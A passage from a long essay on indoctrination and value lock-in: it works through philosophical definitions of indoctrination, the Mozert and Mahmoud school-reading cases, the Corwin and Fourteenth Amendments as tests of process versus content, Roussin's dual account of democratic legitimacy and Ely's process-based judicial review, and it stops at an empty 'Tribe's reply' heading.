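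The philosopher R. M. Hare objected that the content mark implies that "there is a right content" and that the teacher knows what it is. This is the charge of partisanship again, and the history of American schools gives it some support. V. T. Thayer, who favoured secular public education, described how early public schools in mainly Protestant communities became "non-sectarian". They left out the tenets on which Protestants disagreed but kept teaching those they shared, which Catholic families would presumably not have considered neutral.

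Civic education raises a similar problem. Ranalli points out in *Indoctrination* that teaching pupils why democracy is just also promotes an ideology. A defender of the content mark can reply that only false or unjustified ideologies count, but reasonable people disagree about which those are. When Peterson taught peace studies at an American high school, people who knew nothing about her lessons or methods accused the course of indoctrination every year. She concluded that critics of such courses often use the word simply to condemn material they dislike.

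### Multiplication tables and the method mark

Identifying indoctrination by its method should, in principle, treat all creeds alike. Ben Spiecker's list of suspect methods includes appealing to an absolute authority, breaking the rules of reasoning, hiding relevant evidence and ignoring critical questions. A Marxist, a Catholic or a liberal could use any of these.

Good teachers use uncritical methods too. Children often learn that seven eights are fifty-six by chanting it, and the teacher neither proves it nor invites dissent. Hare concluded that method alone could not make teaching indoctrination, though it might be a clue to what the teacher intends. McGucken's comparison is awkward here because, if chanting the tables is harmless and chanting the catechism is not, the difference seems to lie in the content.

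A test based on method also misses some cases. Ranalli describes pupils whose teachers tell them that God exists and give them arguments for it and replies to the usual objections. The pupils can debate the matter competently, but many people would still say that their teachers had indoctrinated them. A school that wants to produce firm believers may have good reason to teach its pupils to argue.

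### Intention and outcome

Ivan Snook proposed that to indoctrinate is to teach with the intention that pupils believe something regardless of the evidence. By this definition, drilling pupils in multiplication tables need not be indoctrination, since a teacher can do it without wanting them to ignore a proof that those tables are wrong.

But *Intention Is Not Enough* (Burtt, 2007) gives two counterexamples to Snook's definition. A teacher with strong religious convictions may sincerely believe that all possible evidence supports them. She presents what she takes to be good reasons and doesn't intend to indoctrinate anyone, but because she has authority and chooses what the class considers, her pupils end up closed to contrary evidence. Another teacher intends to indoctrinate but is so incompetent that her pupils see through her. Under Snook's definition, the second teacher is indoctrinating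 and the first is not, which seems the wrong way round.

Peterson tries to repair the intention mark by asking teachers to consider the outcomes they are likely to produce, not just the ones they hope for. She also argues that a school as a whole can indoctrinate through its rules, traditions and curriculum, even if no single teacher is responsible. She compares this to American harassment cases in which courts held the school liable rather than any individual. The idea that a school has intentions is strained, but institutions can clearly close minds without anyone planning it, as happened with the system that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

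Thomas Green, writing at about the same time as Wilson, put more weight on the result. He held that indoctrinated pupils mistakenly think their beliefs are based on good evidence. Indoctrination therefore differs from threats, because people who act under a threat know that somebody is forcing them. Green thought a teacher could even indoctrinate pupils with the truth, although they would not *know* it was true.

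Ranalli's counterexample is a class that learns the Earth is round and dogmatically refuses to consider anything else. The teacher never mentions flat-earther arguments, because that might suggest there was a serious debate. By the outcome mark this is indoctrination, but it seems harmless. Ranalli, who defends a version of the outcome mark, allows that some indoctrination may be innocent, but this case seems innocent mainly because the Earth really is round. The outcome mark can be used to identify indoctrination without looking at content, but it is not always enough to judge whether the indoctrination is bad.

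### A concept built to serve an ideal

According to Lang, the philosophers in this debate were building a concept of indoctrination that would protect the liberal ideal of the rationally autonomous person, rather than discovering what indoctrination is. The content mark rests on the assumption that schools should teach only what objective evidence supports. The method and outcome marks rest on the assumption that learners should reach their beliefs through their own reason, and the intention mark on the assumption that moral acts come from individuals who rationally choose them. Defined this way, indoctrination is the opposite of liberal learning, and religious education is suspect from the start.

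Lang compares the philosophers to farmers who think they are only clearing stones from a field and don't notice that they are building a wall against their neighbours, so he isn't alleging a conspiracy.

Lang finds further evidence in how defenders of religious schools now argue. Ronald Laura and Michael Leahy say that every belief system rests on basic beliefs that resist disproof, so resisting disproof does not make religious beliefs less rational. Elmer Thiessen defends religious teaching that respects a child's normal growth towards autonomy. Lang regards such disputes as "internal squabbling" because both sides accept the liberal standard. Hardly anyone now defends indoctrination openly, as McGucken did.

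Lang's history is plausible, but a concept may be sound whatever its original purpose. People who reject liberalism can still object to a teacher who hides relevant evidence, and Lang grants that liberals are not the only ones concerned with justifying beliefs. His argument is stronger against people who claim the four marks are neutral than against people willing to defend autonomy as a value.

### Why nobody consents to their first values

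The philosopher Sonia Maria Pavel raises a more practical problem in *The Limits of “Indoctrination” Talk* (2026), an essay on the Blog of the APA. She asks what a primary-school teacher may put on the classroom walls. An American flag with "In God We Trust" beneath it favours some outlooks over others. Adding the flags of other countries brings new complaints. One teacher in Idaho was reprimanded for a sign that read "Everyone is welcome here" and showed raised hands of different skin tones. Leaving the walls bare also shapes children, but in a different direction.

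Procedural criteria are little help to this teacher, because they forbid bypassing her pupils' reason while she is still helping to form it. Pavel asks what it would mean for second graders to be suitably open-minded about their attachment to a flag, or ready to give up the belief that all are welcome if they met contrary evidence. Much the same is true of older students. She took up philosophy partly because Socrates impressed her when she was young, and she doubts that anybody's convictions could meet a strict standard of autonomy.

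Some philosophers therefore look beyond the classroom to the pupil's family and community. Pavel thinks this approach is more promising, but says it brings in substantive judgements. A child who believed unquestioningly in individual liberty would probably arouse less suspicion than one with an unquestioning religious faith. In her view, talk of indoctrination lets people avoid the harder question of what children ought to learn.

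Her point about young children applies outside school too, because nobody consents to their first values. Children acquire a language, a sense of what is fair or disgusting, and loyalties to particular people before they can evaluate any of these. Like JoJo, the tyrant's son, they later judge their upbringing by the standards it gave them. Parents cannot avoid passing on values by keeping quiet, since children also learn from what their parents do.

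If every value that took hold without consent failed the process test, all upbringing would fail it, including the most liberal. The test's defenders therefore need a criterion other than consent to distinguish a good upbringing from a bad one.

### Leaving a pupil able to reconsider

The most promising answer is that some ways of teaching leave pupils better able to reconsider what they were taught. Green accepted that a parent may teach a small child to fear a hot stove before the child can follow the reasons, but he thought indoctrination acceptable only if reasons could later support the beliefs. Multiplication tables meet this condition because a child who comes to doubt that seven eights are fifty-six can lay out seven rows of eight beans and count them.

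Suppose two schools teach the same catechism to six-year-olds. When the pupils reach fourteen, one school answers their awkward questions and the other punishes them for asking. None of the children consented to the catechism, but those at the first school are in a better position to decide whether they still believe it. An inspector could see this difference in method without knowing whether the catechism is true.

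Burtt supports this approach by looking at habits instead of single lessons. Because teaching is a long relationship, he asks whether a teacher's conduct tends over time to make pupils hold beliefs without evidence. Peace educators make pupils more autonomous by training them to test patriotic appeals for war against facts and moral principles. But they are indoctrinating, even in the cause of peace, if they rely instead on group loyalty and unthinking respect for authority.

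This approach survives most of Pavel's criticism because it compares ways of teaching without requiring any of them to be free of non-rational influence. The comparison will often be difficult, especially with young children. The approach also assumes that being able to reconsider is good for a child. Parents who believe their child could lose eternal life by abandoning the faith may see that ability as a danger.

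### *Mozert*: an objection to exposure

Seven families in Tennessee took a related complaint to court. In 1983 the Hawkins County schools adopted a series of Holt, Rinehart and Winston reading textbooks for grades one to eight. The schools taught "critical reading", in which pupils evaluate what they read and compare the ideas in it. Vicki Frost, who described herself as a born-again Christian, found a story involving telepathy in her daughter's sixth-grade textbook. She then spent more than 200 hours on the series and listed seventeen categories of offensive material, including evolution, magic and pacifism.

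Frost and another parent, Bob Mozert, also objected to passages that introduced children to other religions and values without calling them wrong. A more balanced selection of stories would not have satisfied Frost, who testified that there was "no way" to present certain themes, such as evolution and feminism, without offending her beliefs.

At first, some schools let the children use other books. In November 1983 the school board voted unanimously to end these arrangements, and schools briefly suspended several children who refused to read the Holt series. Most of the children moved to homeschooling, religious schools or public schools elsewhere. One came back because his family couldn't afford an alternative.

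The families sued under the Free Exercise Clause of the First Amendment, which protects the practice of religion. They wanted to withdraw their own children from the lessons, not to ban the books. In an early ruling, *Mozert v. Hawkins County Public Schools*, the district court observed that the families were complaining of "mere exposure" to ideas they found offensive and did not allege that anyone had forced the children to profess a belief. After a trial, the court nevertheless ruled for the families in 1986. It ordered the schools to excuse the children from reading class and awarded the families $51,531.

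In August 1987 three federal appeal judges unanimously reversed that decision, as Education Week (1987) reported. Chief Judge Pierce Lively (1987), in *Mozert v. Hawkins County Board of Education*, based the main opinion on the difference between exposure and compulsion. A school may not make pupils affirm or deny a religious belief, or do something their religion forbids. In 1943, for instance, the Supreme Court had ruled that a state could not force Jehovah's Witnesses to salute the flag, because the salute declared a belief. But Hawkins County only required pupils to read and discuss the stories and listen to what others thought. They could give a biblical interpretation in class.

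Frost had also testified that her family could not accept other religious views "on an equal basis with ours". Lively answered that the schools were teaching a "civil tolerance", meaning that people should live and let live but need not believe all religions are equally true.

Judge Kennedy agreed with Lively but added that the requirement would be lawful even if it did burden the families' religion, because schools had a compelling interest in teaching children to think critically about controversial subjects and form their own judgements. This reasoning addresses the families' complaint more directly, since they did not want their children to form their own judgements on matters they thought the Bible had already settled.

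### Neutral in aim but not in effect

The legal scholar Nomi Stolzenberg gave the parents' complaint a more sympathetic reading in *"He Drew a Circle That Shut Me Out"* (1993). She argued that even-handed exposure to many beliefs itself teaches that a faith is one view among several, which each person may examine and then accept or reject. This contradicts the beliefs of people who regard their faith as simply the truth, however politely the teacher presents it. On this reading, Lively's distinction between exposure and indoctrination presupposes a liberal idea of what it is to hold a belief.

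Frost's testimony fits this interpretation. She could tolerate an occasional mention of most of the themes she disliked, but objected to their constant repetition and to the message of the series as a whole.

The county's policy was arguably neutral in aim. The superintendent stated that neither the books nor the teachers promoted any particular value or religion, and nobody showed that the board wanted to weaken the families' faith. But the policy's effect was not neutral. Families who already regarded religion as a matter of personal judgement lost nothing by it, while Frost and the others had to accept the lessons or find another school. It is less clear whether the books would have changed the children's beliefs, since the families' witnesses said only that the books "could" or "might" do so.

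In *Liberal Civic Education and Religious Fundamentalism* (1995), the political theorist Stephen Macedo defended such teaching while accepting that its effects are uneven. He argued that a liberal democracy needs citizens who can cooperate with people of other faiths, and that preparing children for this cannot suit every faith equally well. He thought public schools should not teach that any religion is false, but he denied that the state owes families compensation whenever civic education makes their beliefs harder to pass on.

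Macedo's answer is more candid than the superintendent's. He defends even-handed teaching by pointing to the kind of citizen it helps to produce, which is partly a claim about good values. A supporter of the process test who gives the same answer can no longer claim to be neutral between Frost and the school board.

### *Mahmoud*: the Supreme Court's different answer

Parents in Montgomery County, Maryland, had more success nearly four decades later. In the 2022–2023 school year, the county's school board added books with gay and transgender characters to English lessons because the existing books had none. The dispute concerned five storybooks for children in kindergarten through fifth grade. In *Prince & Knight*, for example, a prince falls in love with a knight, and the whole kingdom celebrates their wedding.

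At first, the board told parents when teachers would use the books and let them withdraw their children. In March 2023 it said it would stop doing both. A school official said that teachers and principals could not manage the growing number of requests, and that letting some children leave would expose others to stigma. More than a thousand parents signed a petition against the change. A group that included Muslim, Catholic and Ukrainian Orthodox parents then sued to have their own children excused.

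In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (June 2025), the Supreme Court voted six to three to grant the parents a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. The board had to tell the parents in advance when it would use the books and let their children miss those lessons.

Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, denied that this was a case of mere exposure. He called the books "unmistakably normative" because they presented some values for children to celebrate and others to reject. The board had also suggested replies for teachers to give pupils, such as "That comment is hurtful" if a child said that a character born a girl couldn't be a boy.

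Alito added that the right question was whether the lessons would substantially interfere with a child's religious development or pose "a very real threat of undermining" the beliefs that parents wanted to pass on, not whether they involved only exposure. He took this standard from *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), in which the Court let Amish parents keep their children out of school after the eighth grade. Lively had treated *Yoder* as an exceptional case, but Alito found a general principle in it. The board therefore needed an extremely strong justification for refusing to excuse the children. Its argument that opt-outs were unworkable failed, partly because the board already allowed them for sex education.

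The children's age mattered to this reasoning. Alito thought high school students might understand that widespread approval doesn't make something right, but very young children probably would not. Pavel also doubts that young children can assess what they encounter in class. But she wants an open argument about what schools should teach, whereas the Court expressed no view on the books' educational value and left the decision about each child to the parents.

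Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought the majority had invented a right to avoid ideas. In her view, the books showed children that LGBTQ people exist and that their families may celebrate their marriages. She warned that almost any lesson might conflict with some parent's religion, so schools would face impossible administrative burdens or quietly drop material that might lead to lawsuits.

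The justices also disagreed about the plot of the picture book *Uncle Bobby's Wedding*, in which a girl named Chloe is unhappy that her favourite uncle is going to marry his boyfriend. Sotomayor pointed out that Chloe is afraid she and her uncle will no longer have fun together. Alito thought the book was "coy" about her reason and found a moral message in her mother's reply that adults who love each other sometimes get married. So even deciding whether a lesson exposes children to a view or urges them to accept it can require a judgement about content.

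Lively's rule against compelled belief is easier to apply, but it may permit too much. Alito objected that the dissent's similar rule would allow teachers to ridicule their pupils' religion. Sotomayor replied that ridicule might count as coercion. But to apply a rule that covers ridicule, a court has to consider how a lesson affects a child as well as what the child must say or do.

Neither court made the children's own consent the test. A child who misses *Prince & Knight* gets more of their first values from their parents, who did not ask for consent either, and may later have fewer alternatives to compare those values with. But giving schools the final say is also risky. Although a strict family can close a child's mind as effectively as a strict school, a government that controls every school can give the same first values to a whole generation. Justice Clarence Thomas, who joined the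 majority, recalled that Oregon once required nearly all children to attend public school, partly to Americanise the children of immigrants. The Supreme Court struck down that law in 1925, denying that a state has any general power to "standardize its children".

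## The Corwin Amendment and the Fourteenth Amendment: when process and content disagree

The Supreme Court struck down Oregon's school law under the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to deny anyone due process or the equal protection of the laws. Few people today would object to those protections, but before the amendment took effect in 1868, Congress told ten Southern states that they had to ratify it to regain their seats. In 1861, Congress had followed the rules when it approved the Corwin Amendment, which was meant to protect slavery. The process test and the content test seem to give opposite results for the two amendments.

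Under Article V of the Constitution, two-thirds of each house of Congress must vote to propose an amendment, and three-quarters of the states must then ratify it. An amendment is unlikely to pass both stages without support in most parts of the country, which is why many lawyers treat the Constitution as the will of the people.

### An amendment to protect slavery

After Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in November 1860, seven slave states declared they had left the Union. Congress looked for a concession that might bring them back, or at least keep the other slave states from leaving. Representative Thomas Corwin of Ohio, a Republican, proposed a constitutional amendment promising that the federal government would never touch slavery in the states. The Freedmen and Southern Society Project's *Proposed Constitutional Amendment Protecting Slavery* reproduces the official text, which doesn't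 contain the word "slavery". The text forbids any future amendment that would "authorize or give to Congress the power to abolish or interfere" with a state's "domestic institutions", including that of "persons held to labor or service".

An earlier version fell short of two-thirds in the House, which then passed Corwin's on 28 February 1861 by 133 votes to 65, one more than it needed. The Senate sat through two nights. According to The Gettysburg Compiler's *The Corwin Amendment* (2017), Senator Stephen Douglas refused every call for a recess because he feared a break would kill the amendment. At about 5:20 in the morning on 4 March, the day of Lincoln's inauguration, the Senate passed it by 24 votes to 12, exactly two-thirds. The official text is dated 2 March, probably because the sitting had begun that day. Most members from the seceding states had already gone home, but Congress had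 also passed earlier amendments by two-thirds of those voting. Lincoln said in his inaugural address that he had no objection to making the promise "express and irrevocable".

Kentucky, Ohio, Rhode Island, Maryland and Illinois ratified the amendment between 1861 and 1863, but it needed twenty-six states, and the war soon made it pointless. Congress had set no deadline, so the amendment is technically still before the states. Ohio withdrew its ratification in 1864, and Rhode Island withdrew its own in June 2026.

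According to DocsTeach, a teaching site of the US National Archives, Corwin meant the amendment to be unamendable. Its wording may not have achieved that, so a later generation might have repealed it and then abolished slavery. Any slave state could also still have ended slavery within its own borders. Congress and the states could likewise repeal the Fourteenth Amendment under Article V. Neither amendment is a full value lock-in, but both were attempts to protect a value from being changed by ordinary majorities.

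### Ratification under military rule

The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865. Southern states responded with the Black Codes, which were vagrancy and labour laws designed to keep Black people in something close to slavery. Abolition also threatened to make the white South more powerful. Crum (2022) explains in *The Lawfulness of the Fifteenth Amendment* that the Constitution had counted an enslaved person as three-fifths of a person when allotting seats in the House. Freed people would count in full even though they could not vote, and contemporaries estimated that this would give the South fifteen more seats.

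The Fourteenth Amendment addressed both problems. It made nearly everyone born in the country a citizen, guaranteed equal protection, and reduced a state's seats if the state kept adult male citizens from voting. It also barred from office people who had sworn to support the Constitution and then joined the rebellion. But people at the time understood equal protection not to cover voting, and half of the states still excluded Black voters after ratification. A state could also exclude women without losing any seats.

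Congress proposed the Fourteenth Amendment in June 1866, after refusing to seat the members the Southern states had elected. It won 120 votes in the House and 33 in the Senate, none of them from Democrats. With the Southern members present, it would have failed, because it would have needed 162 votes in the House and 48 in the Senate (Colby 2013, *Originalism and the Ratification of the Fourteenth Amendment*).

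Tennessee ratified the Fourteenth Amendment quickly, but only after supporters had opponents arrested and dragged into the legislative chamber to make up a quorum. The other ten former Confederate states rejected it, several unanimously. Virginia's lower house voted 74 to 1 against it. White Southerners objected to racial equality and to the new federal powers. They also objected to the process, because a Congress without Southern members had written the amendment.

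In March 1867, six years after proposing the Corwin Amendment, Congress passed the First Reconstruction Act. It declared that the ten states had no legal governments and put them under military rule. To regain their seats in Congress, they had to write new constitutions, let Black men vote and ratify the Fourteenth Amendment. Most of the existing governments had ratified the Thirteenth Amendment, and the Secretary of State, William Seward, had counted their ratifications. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman asks why these governments could validly ratify that amendment but not reject the Fourteenth.

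Meanwhile, support was weakening in the North. Ohio withdrew its ratification in January 1868. New Jersey later did the same, and its legislature overrode the governor, who had vetoed the withdrawal as unlawful. On 20 July, Seward listed ratifications from twenty-nine of the thirty-seven states, one more than necessary. His list included Ohio and New Jersey, but he admitted that he was unsure whether their withdrawals were valid. The next day, Congress counted both states and declared the amendment ratified. Georgia ratified that same day, which brought the total without Ohio and New Jersey to the required twenty-eight. Congress had put seven of those twenty-eight states under military rule.

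### The dispute over the Fourteenth Amendment's lawfulness

Scholars still argue about whether the adoption of the Fourteenth Amendment satisfied Article V, although, as Crum says, nobody seriously proposes to remove it. Scholars who defend its adoption rely on quite different ideas of proper process.

One defence, which Christopher Green makes in *The History of the Loyal Denominator* (2018), is that only states with seats in Congress should count towards ratification, which leaves out the rebel states. By mid-February 1867, nineteen of the twenty-five states that had stayed in the Union had ratified, just over three-quarters. On this count, the amendment was already law before the Reconstruction Act, so Congress's later threats made no difference and Ohio and New Jersey withdrew too late. But Congress never officially adopted this way of counting. It also replaces one fault with another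 under the process test, because it deals with the coercion of the Southern states by excluding them from a decision that still bound them.

Ackerman accepts that Congress broke Article V, but he thinks the American people can also change their constitution outside it, through a long political struggle. In such a struggle, a movement proposes a transformation, the country debates it intensely, and the institutions that opposed it give way. In 1866 the Republicans campaigned for the amendment in the North and won by a landslide. Ackerman thinks the 1868 election settled the matter. The Democrats ran on a platform that called the Reconstruction Acts "unconstitutional, revolutionary, and void", and they lost.

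Michael McConnell argued in reply that Ackerman's stages also fit the rise of Jim Crow, the system of racial segregation that Southern states built after Reconstruction. If he is right, a sufficiently determined movement could, by Ackerman's standard, legitimately undo much of what the Fourteenth Amendment was meant to achieve. A defender of pure process has to accept this or add a condition about content.

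Akhil Amar relies on a clause of the Constitution that guarantees every state a republican form of government. He argues that states that denied the vote to a large share of their free men were not republican, so Congress could rebuild them. Many Northern states also excluded Black men, but Black people made up less than two per cent of the North's population. This defence gives Congress a legal basis for its demands, but it depends on judging what kind of government the Southern states had, which is at least partly a judgement about content.

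John Harrison, by contrast, requires little of either process or content. He argues that a government in actual control of a state can bind it, even if that government came to power unlawfully, and that threats don't invalidate a ratification. International law has traditionally treated peace treaties the same way. This may be sound law, since people need to know what their constitution is, but a treaty can bind a defeated country even if nobody thinks it agreed freely.

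Colby sets the legal question aside and distinguishes moral from democratic legitimacy. He thinks the Fourteenth Amendment "surely enjoyed moral legitimacy" because racism is wrong, but had no democratic legitimacy because the necessary supermajority of the people never agreed to it. He uses this to criticize originalism, the theory that judges should give the Constitution the meaning it had when the people adopted it. He argues that if the people never adopted the amendment, originalists cannot appeal to popular consent when they interpret it.

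Colby adds that the amendment's origins matter little to its authority now, since nearly everyone accepts it. This acceptance is some evidence in the amendment's favour, but Americans grew up under it and probably learned some of their ideas of equality from it. The same difficulty arose with Elsa's gratitude to her cult. Americans are better placed than Elsa, because they have been free to hear the case against the amendment and to repeal it.

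### Enslaved people and the inclusion question

Someone who thought a good process meant following Article V would have to prefer the Corwin Amendment to the Fourteenth. Congress proposed the Corwin Amendment by the required majorities and didn't threaten any state into ratifying it. If twenty-one more legislatures had ratified it, it would by that standard have been adopted through a better process than the Fourteenth Amendment, which guaranteed equal citizenship.

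Defenders of the process test can reply that the Corwin Amendment fails it, even if the Senate counted its votes correctly, because enslaved people were excluded. Nearly four million people lived in slavery in 1860, and none of them had any say in an amendment that would have helped to keep them there.

The same reply improves the Fourteenth Amendment's record. In 1866 Governor Jonathan Worth of North Carolina predicted that no Southern state "where the people are free to vote" would adopt it. He can only have meant white men, because only they could vote. In 1868 Black men voted too, and North Carolina ratified the amendment. According to Crum, Black voters had effective majorities in five Southern states, and between 70 and 90 per cent of them turned out. The legislatures that ratified the amendment in 1868 therefore represented many more of the people they governed than those that had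 rejected it.

This makes it hard to treat the earlier refusals as the free choice of the South, but it doesn't completely remove the doubts about how the amendment was ratified. The new electorates still had to ratify it to end military rule, so nobody can be sure whether they would have done so otherwise. In five states, more than 47,000 former Confederates lost the vote, and women could not vote at all.

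The reply depends on an answer to the inclusion question, which was a large part of what Americans disagreed about in 1861. In 1857 the Supreme Court had ruled in *Dred Scott v. Sandford* that Black Americans could not be citizens. A Kentucky legislator who believed this could sincerely say that the whole people must consent to a constitution, and then vote for Corwin's amendment without thinking he had left anyone out. To show that he was wrong, a critic has to argue that enslaved people had as much right to a say as he did. The opening sentence of the Fourteenth Amendment, which made Black Americans citizens, rests on much the same judgement. So the process test gives the right verdict on Corwin's amendment only if we assume a value that the Fourteenth Amendment later wrote into the Constitution.

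Voting on who must have a say requires somebody to decide first who may vote, so it does not give defenders of the test a neutral way to settle the question. For this reason, Frederick Whelan argued in 1983 that democratic procedure cannot settle the membership of the group that uses it. The economist Joseph Schumpeter had been willing to let each people define itself, which would have allowed white Southerners to define themselves as the people of the South. Robert Dahl objected that this removes the difference between democracy and oligarchy, since any ruling clique could call itself the people and hold fair votes among its members.

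Dahl himself answered that a democracy must include every adult subject to its laws, except people passing through and those shown to be mentally incapable. This rule clearly includes enslaved adults, but Dahl defended it by arguing that everyone's interests deserve equal consideration and that adults are normally the best judges of their own interests. A slaveholder would have denied both claims about the people he enslaved.

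Robert Goodin started from the idea that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. But whom it affects depends on which options are on the agenda, and that depends on who is already deciding. Goodin concluded that the principle must cover everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which is nearly everyone in the world and perhaps people not yet born. Almost no constitution in history meets this standard. Under it, mill workers in Lancashire who spun American cotton should have had a vote on the Corwin Amendment, and so should American women, whom both amendments left out.

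Facts about effects also don't show that affected people must speak for themselves. Defenders of slavery often claimed that masters looked after the interests of the people they enslaved. Amar uses a similar idea more respectably. According to Crum, he argues that excluding women did not make a state unrepublican, because men could be relied on to represent the women in their lives, whereas white Southerners could not be trusted to represent people they had just held in slavery. Many women at the time disagreed that men could be relied on to represent them. Deciding whose judgment to accept already involves a view about who is entitled to speak for whom.

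A defender of the process test could avoid the question of membership by appealing to force. Slavery rested on whips and patrols, so an amendment that protected it also rested on force, regardless of who counted as part of the people. This is true, and it strengthens the verdict on the Corwin Amendment. But Congress also used soldiers to get the Fourteenth Amendment ratified, and every government forces people to obey its laws. To object more to the slaveholder's force than to the army's, the defender needs a view about what people may rightly be forced to do, and for whose benefit.

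Anyone who gives the inclusion reply therefore concedes that the process test depends on a value. The concession is limited, because someone can hold that all adults are entitled to a say without holding any view about the best religion or way of life. The test can still be fairly neutral between people who accept each other as equals, such as Catholics and Protestants in one town. But it can't be neutral between them and people who believe in natural masters, which was the most important disagreement in 1861.

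Roussin (2019), in *Deux conditions de la légitimité démocratique*, argues that every defence of democracy has to make a similar concession. A procedure need not count people equally, or even have participants. Anyone who prefers a vote among all citizens to a king or a lottery has already decided that people are moral equals who should share in decisions that bind them. Her main example is the philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who defends majority rule because it respects people equally, but also holds that a majority may decide anything, even to abolish democracy. She thinks these positions are inconsistent, because if equality is the reason for holding the vote, people can also appeal to it to criticise the result.

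### Combining the two tests

If neither test is enough by itself, it makes sense to use both. A strict rule would call a lock-in bad if it fails either test, while a lenient rule would call it bad only if it fails both.

| | Corwin Amendment | Fourteenth Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Process test, if only white men need a say | Passes | Fails |
| Process test, if every adult needs a say | Fails | Fails, though less badly than the refusals it replaced |
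| Content test | Fails | Passes |
| Strict rule | Bad | Bad |
| Lenient rule | Bad only if enslaved people needed a say | Not bad |

Both the Corwin Amendment and the Fourteenth Amendment fail the strict rule, which gives no reason to prefer one to the other. A defender might call the Fourteenth Amendment a bad way to settle the matter that turned out well by luck, but this is little help to someone who has to choose. In 1867 the likely alternative to coercion was to leave Black Southerners under governments they had no part in electing. That would have protected the results of earlier force, as refusing to press the peace button would.

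Under the lenient rule, the Fourteenth Amendment is acceptable and the Corwin Amendment is not, once enslaved people count. Most people now agree with both judgments, but the rule is too generous elsewhere. It allows the general's imposed charter because the result is good, and the freely agreed ban on science and philosophy because the process was good.

Roussin proposes a third way of combining process and content, which she calls a dual conception of democratic legitimacy. In her view, every decision a democracy makes must follow proper procedures, but the requirement to make good decisions applies to its decisions as a whole over time. A democracy may therefore sometimes pass a bad law without that law losing its authority. The democracy becomes illegitimate if its decisions persistently violate the values of equality, participation and inclusion on which its procedures rest.

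Roussin defends this by treating democracy as a long process in which each decision is provisional. The losing side of a vote can accept a result it thinks unjust because it may win the argument later. France, for example, created a civil union open to same-sex couples in 1999, and after further debate its parliament opened marriage to them in 2013. Roussin puts procedure first because citizens who disagree about a law will also disagree about whether it is just. If a law could bind people only after they agreed it was just, the vote would settle nothing. The philosopher Eric MacGilvray would weigh procedure against content case by case, but Roussin answers that somebody would still have to do the weighing.

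By Roussin's standard, the Corwin Amendment is illegitimate because it excluded enslaved people. She tolerates ordinary bad laws partly because a later majority can correct them, but the amendment's purpose was to prevent that correction. Any society that fixes a value permanently gets only one decision about it, so it can't rely on its decisions turning out well on average. This weakens Roussin's reason for giving procedure priority, which assumes that people can correct their mistakes.

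The Fourteenth Amendment is harder to judge. Roussin holds that a decision lacks democratic legitimacy if it violates the requirements of inclusion, participation and equality, however good its content. Military rule and the threat of continued exclusion from Congress are serious violations. But she also says a minor irregularity does not disqualify a decision and democratic control can take many forms. Northern voters had endorsed the amendment in the 1866 elections, and Southern legislatures approved it after elections with the widest franchise the South had ever had. Whether this was enough democratic control is open to dispute.

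The larger difficulty is that Congress had no legitimate procedure to follow in the South. The Southern governments of 1866 had excluded Black voters, and Congress replaced those governments by force. We can use a rule that puts procedure first to compare a proper procedure with a shortcut around it, but the rule gives little guidance on creating a proper procedure where none exists.

Crum finds a partial answer in the Fifteenth Amendment, which became part of the Constitution in 1870 and forbade racial discrimination in voting. Most Southern states had seats in the Congress that proposed it, and those states ratified it without any condition attached. If the Southern states count at all, it was the first part of the Constitution that clearly owed its adoption to Black men's votes. The coercion of 1867 had made a fairer process possible within three years, although Southern states later found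 other ways to keep most Black citizens from voting. Congress still coerced Georgia, withdrawing its readmission after it expelled the Black members of its legislature and making it ratify the Fifteenth Amendment to get back in.

Crum concludes that democracies must sometimes take extraordinary steps against people who would destroy them. Almost any conqueror could claim to be doing this. Congress had better grounds than most, because it gave votes to people who had none and left later voters free to amend what it had done. But its case depends on the claim that Black Southerners were entitled to those votes, and white Southern governments denied that they were.

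## John Hart Ely's attempt to judge laws by process alone

Elected legislatures passed the laws that kept most Black Southerners from voting. A court that strikes down such a law overrules the voters' representatives, but if it lets the law stand, the people excluded can't vote to repeal it. The American legal scholar John Hart Ely thought judges could handle cases like this without ruling on whose values are better. In *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), he argued that judges should leave choices between values to elected bodies and step in only when those in power block the channels of political change, or when prejudice shuts a minority out of the political process.

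John Hart Ely's theory is the most fully worked-out attempt to police entrenchment without ruling on values. It bears directly on lock-in because Ely thought a good constitution would contain almost nothing but procedures. Dorf (2005) explains in *The Coherentism of Democracy and Distrust* that Ely thought even a very large majority has no right to put its fundamental values beyond the reach of later legislatures.

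### The footnote in *Carolene Products*

Ely built his theory on a footnote. In *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938), the Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on shipping "filled milk", in which vegetable oil replaces the butterfat, from one state to another. Justice Harlan Stone wrote that judges should normally presume such laws valid. In the fourth footnote, he suggested that they might look harder at three kinds of law:

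- laws that seem to breach a specific prohibition in the Constitution, such as those in the Bill of Rights
- laws that restrict the political processes people would normally use to get bad laws repealed
- laws aimed at religious, national or racial minorities, because prejudice against "discrete and insular minorities" may stop ordinary politics from protecting them.

The first item concerns content, since a judge applies it by comparing a law with a list of protected things. The law clerk who worked on the footnote later revealed that Stone had included this item to win the Chief Justice's support. In *Toward a Representation-reinforcing Mode of Judicial Review*, Ely (1978) accepted it anyway because he thought judges must follow the written law even where it doesn't fit a larger theory. He used the other two items to interpret the Constitution's vaguer promises, such as "equal protection".

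Ely believed that the Court had already worked this way under Earl Warren, its Chief Justice from 1953 to 1969, for whom he had clerked. Alabama, for example, was still electing its legislature from districts based on the 1900 census, which gave rural voters far more seats per head than city voters. The legislators who could have redrawn the map owed their seats to it. In 1964 the Court ordered the state to make its districts roughly equal in population, but did not say what policies the new legislature should adopt. Ely contrasted this with *Lochner v. New York* (1905), in which an earlier Court had struck down a limit on bakers' working hours because it valued freedom of contract.

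Ely used the idea of representation to reconcile opening up politics with protecting minorities. These aims can seem to conflict, since a majority that really rules can outvote a minority and take what it wants. The founders expected lawmakers to live under their own laws and face re-election. These checks protect most people fairly well but do little for a minority, because lawmakers can stay in office by pleasing the majority at the minority's expense. Ely held that representatives must govern in the interest of the whole people. A minority may therefore lose a vote, but it may not lose because the majority is too prejudiced to consider its interests.

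### Tribe's reply

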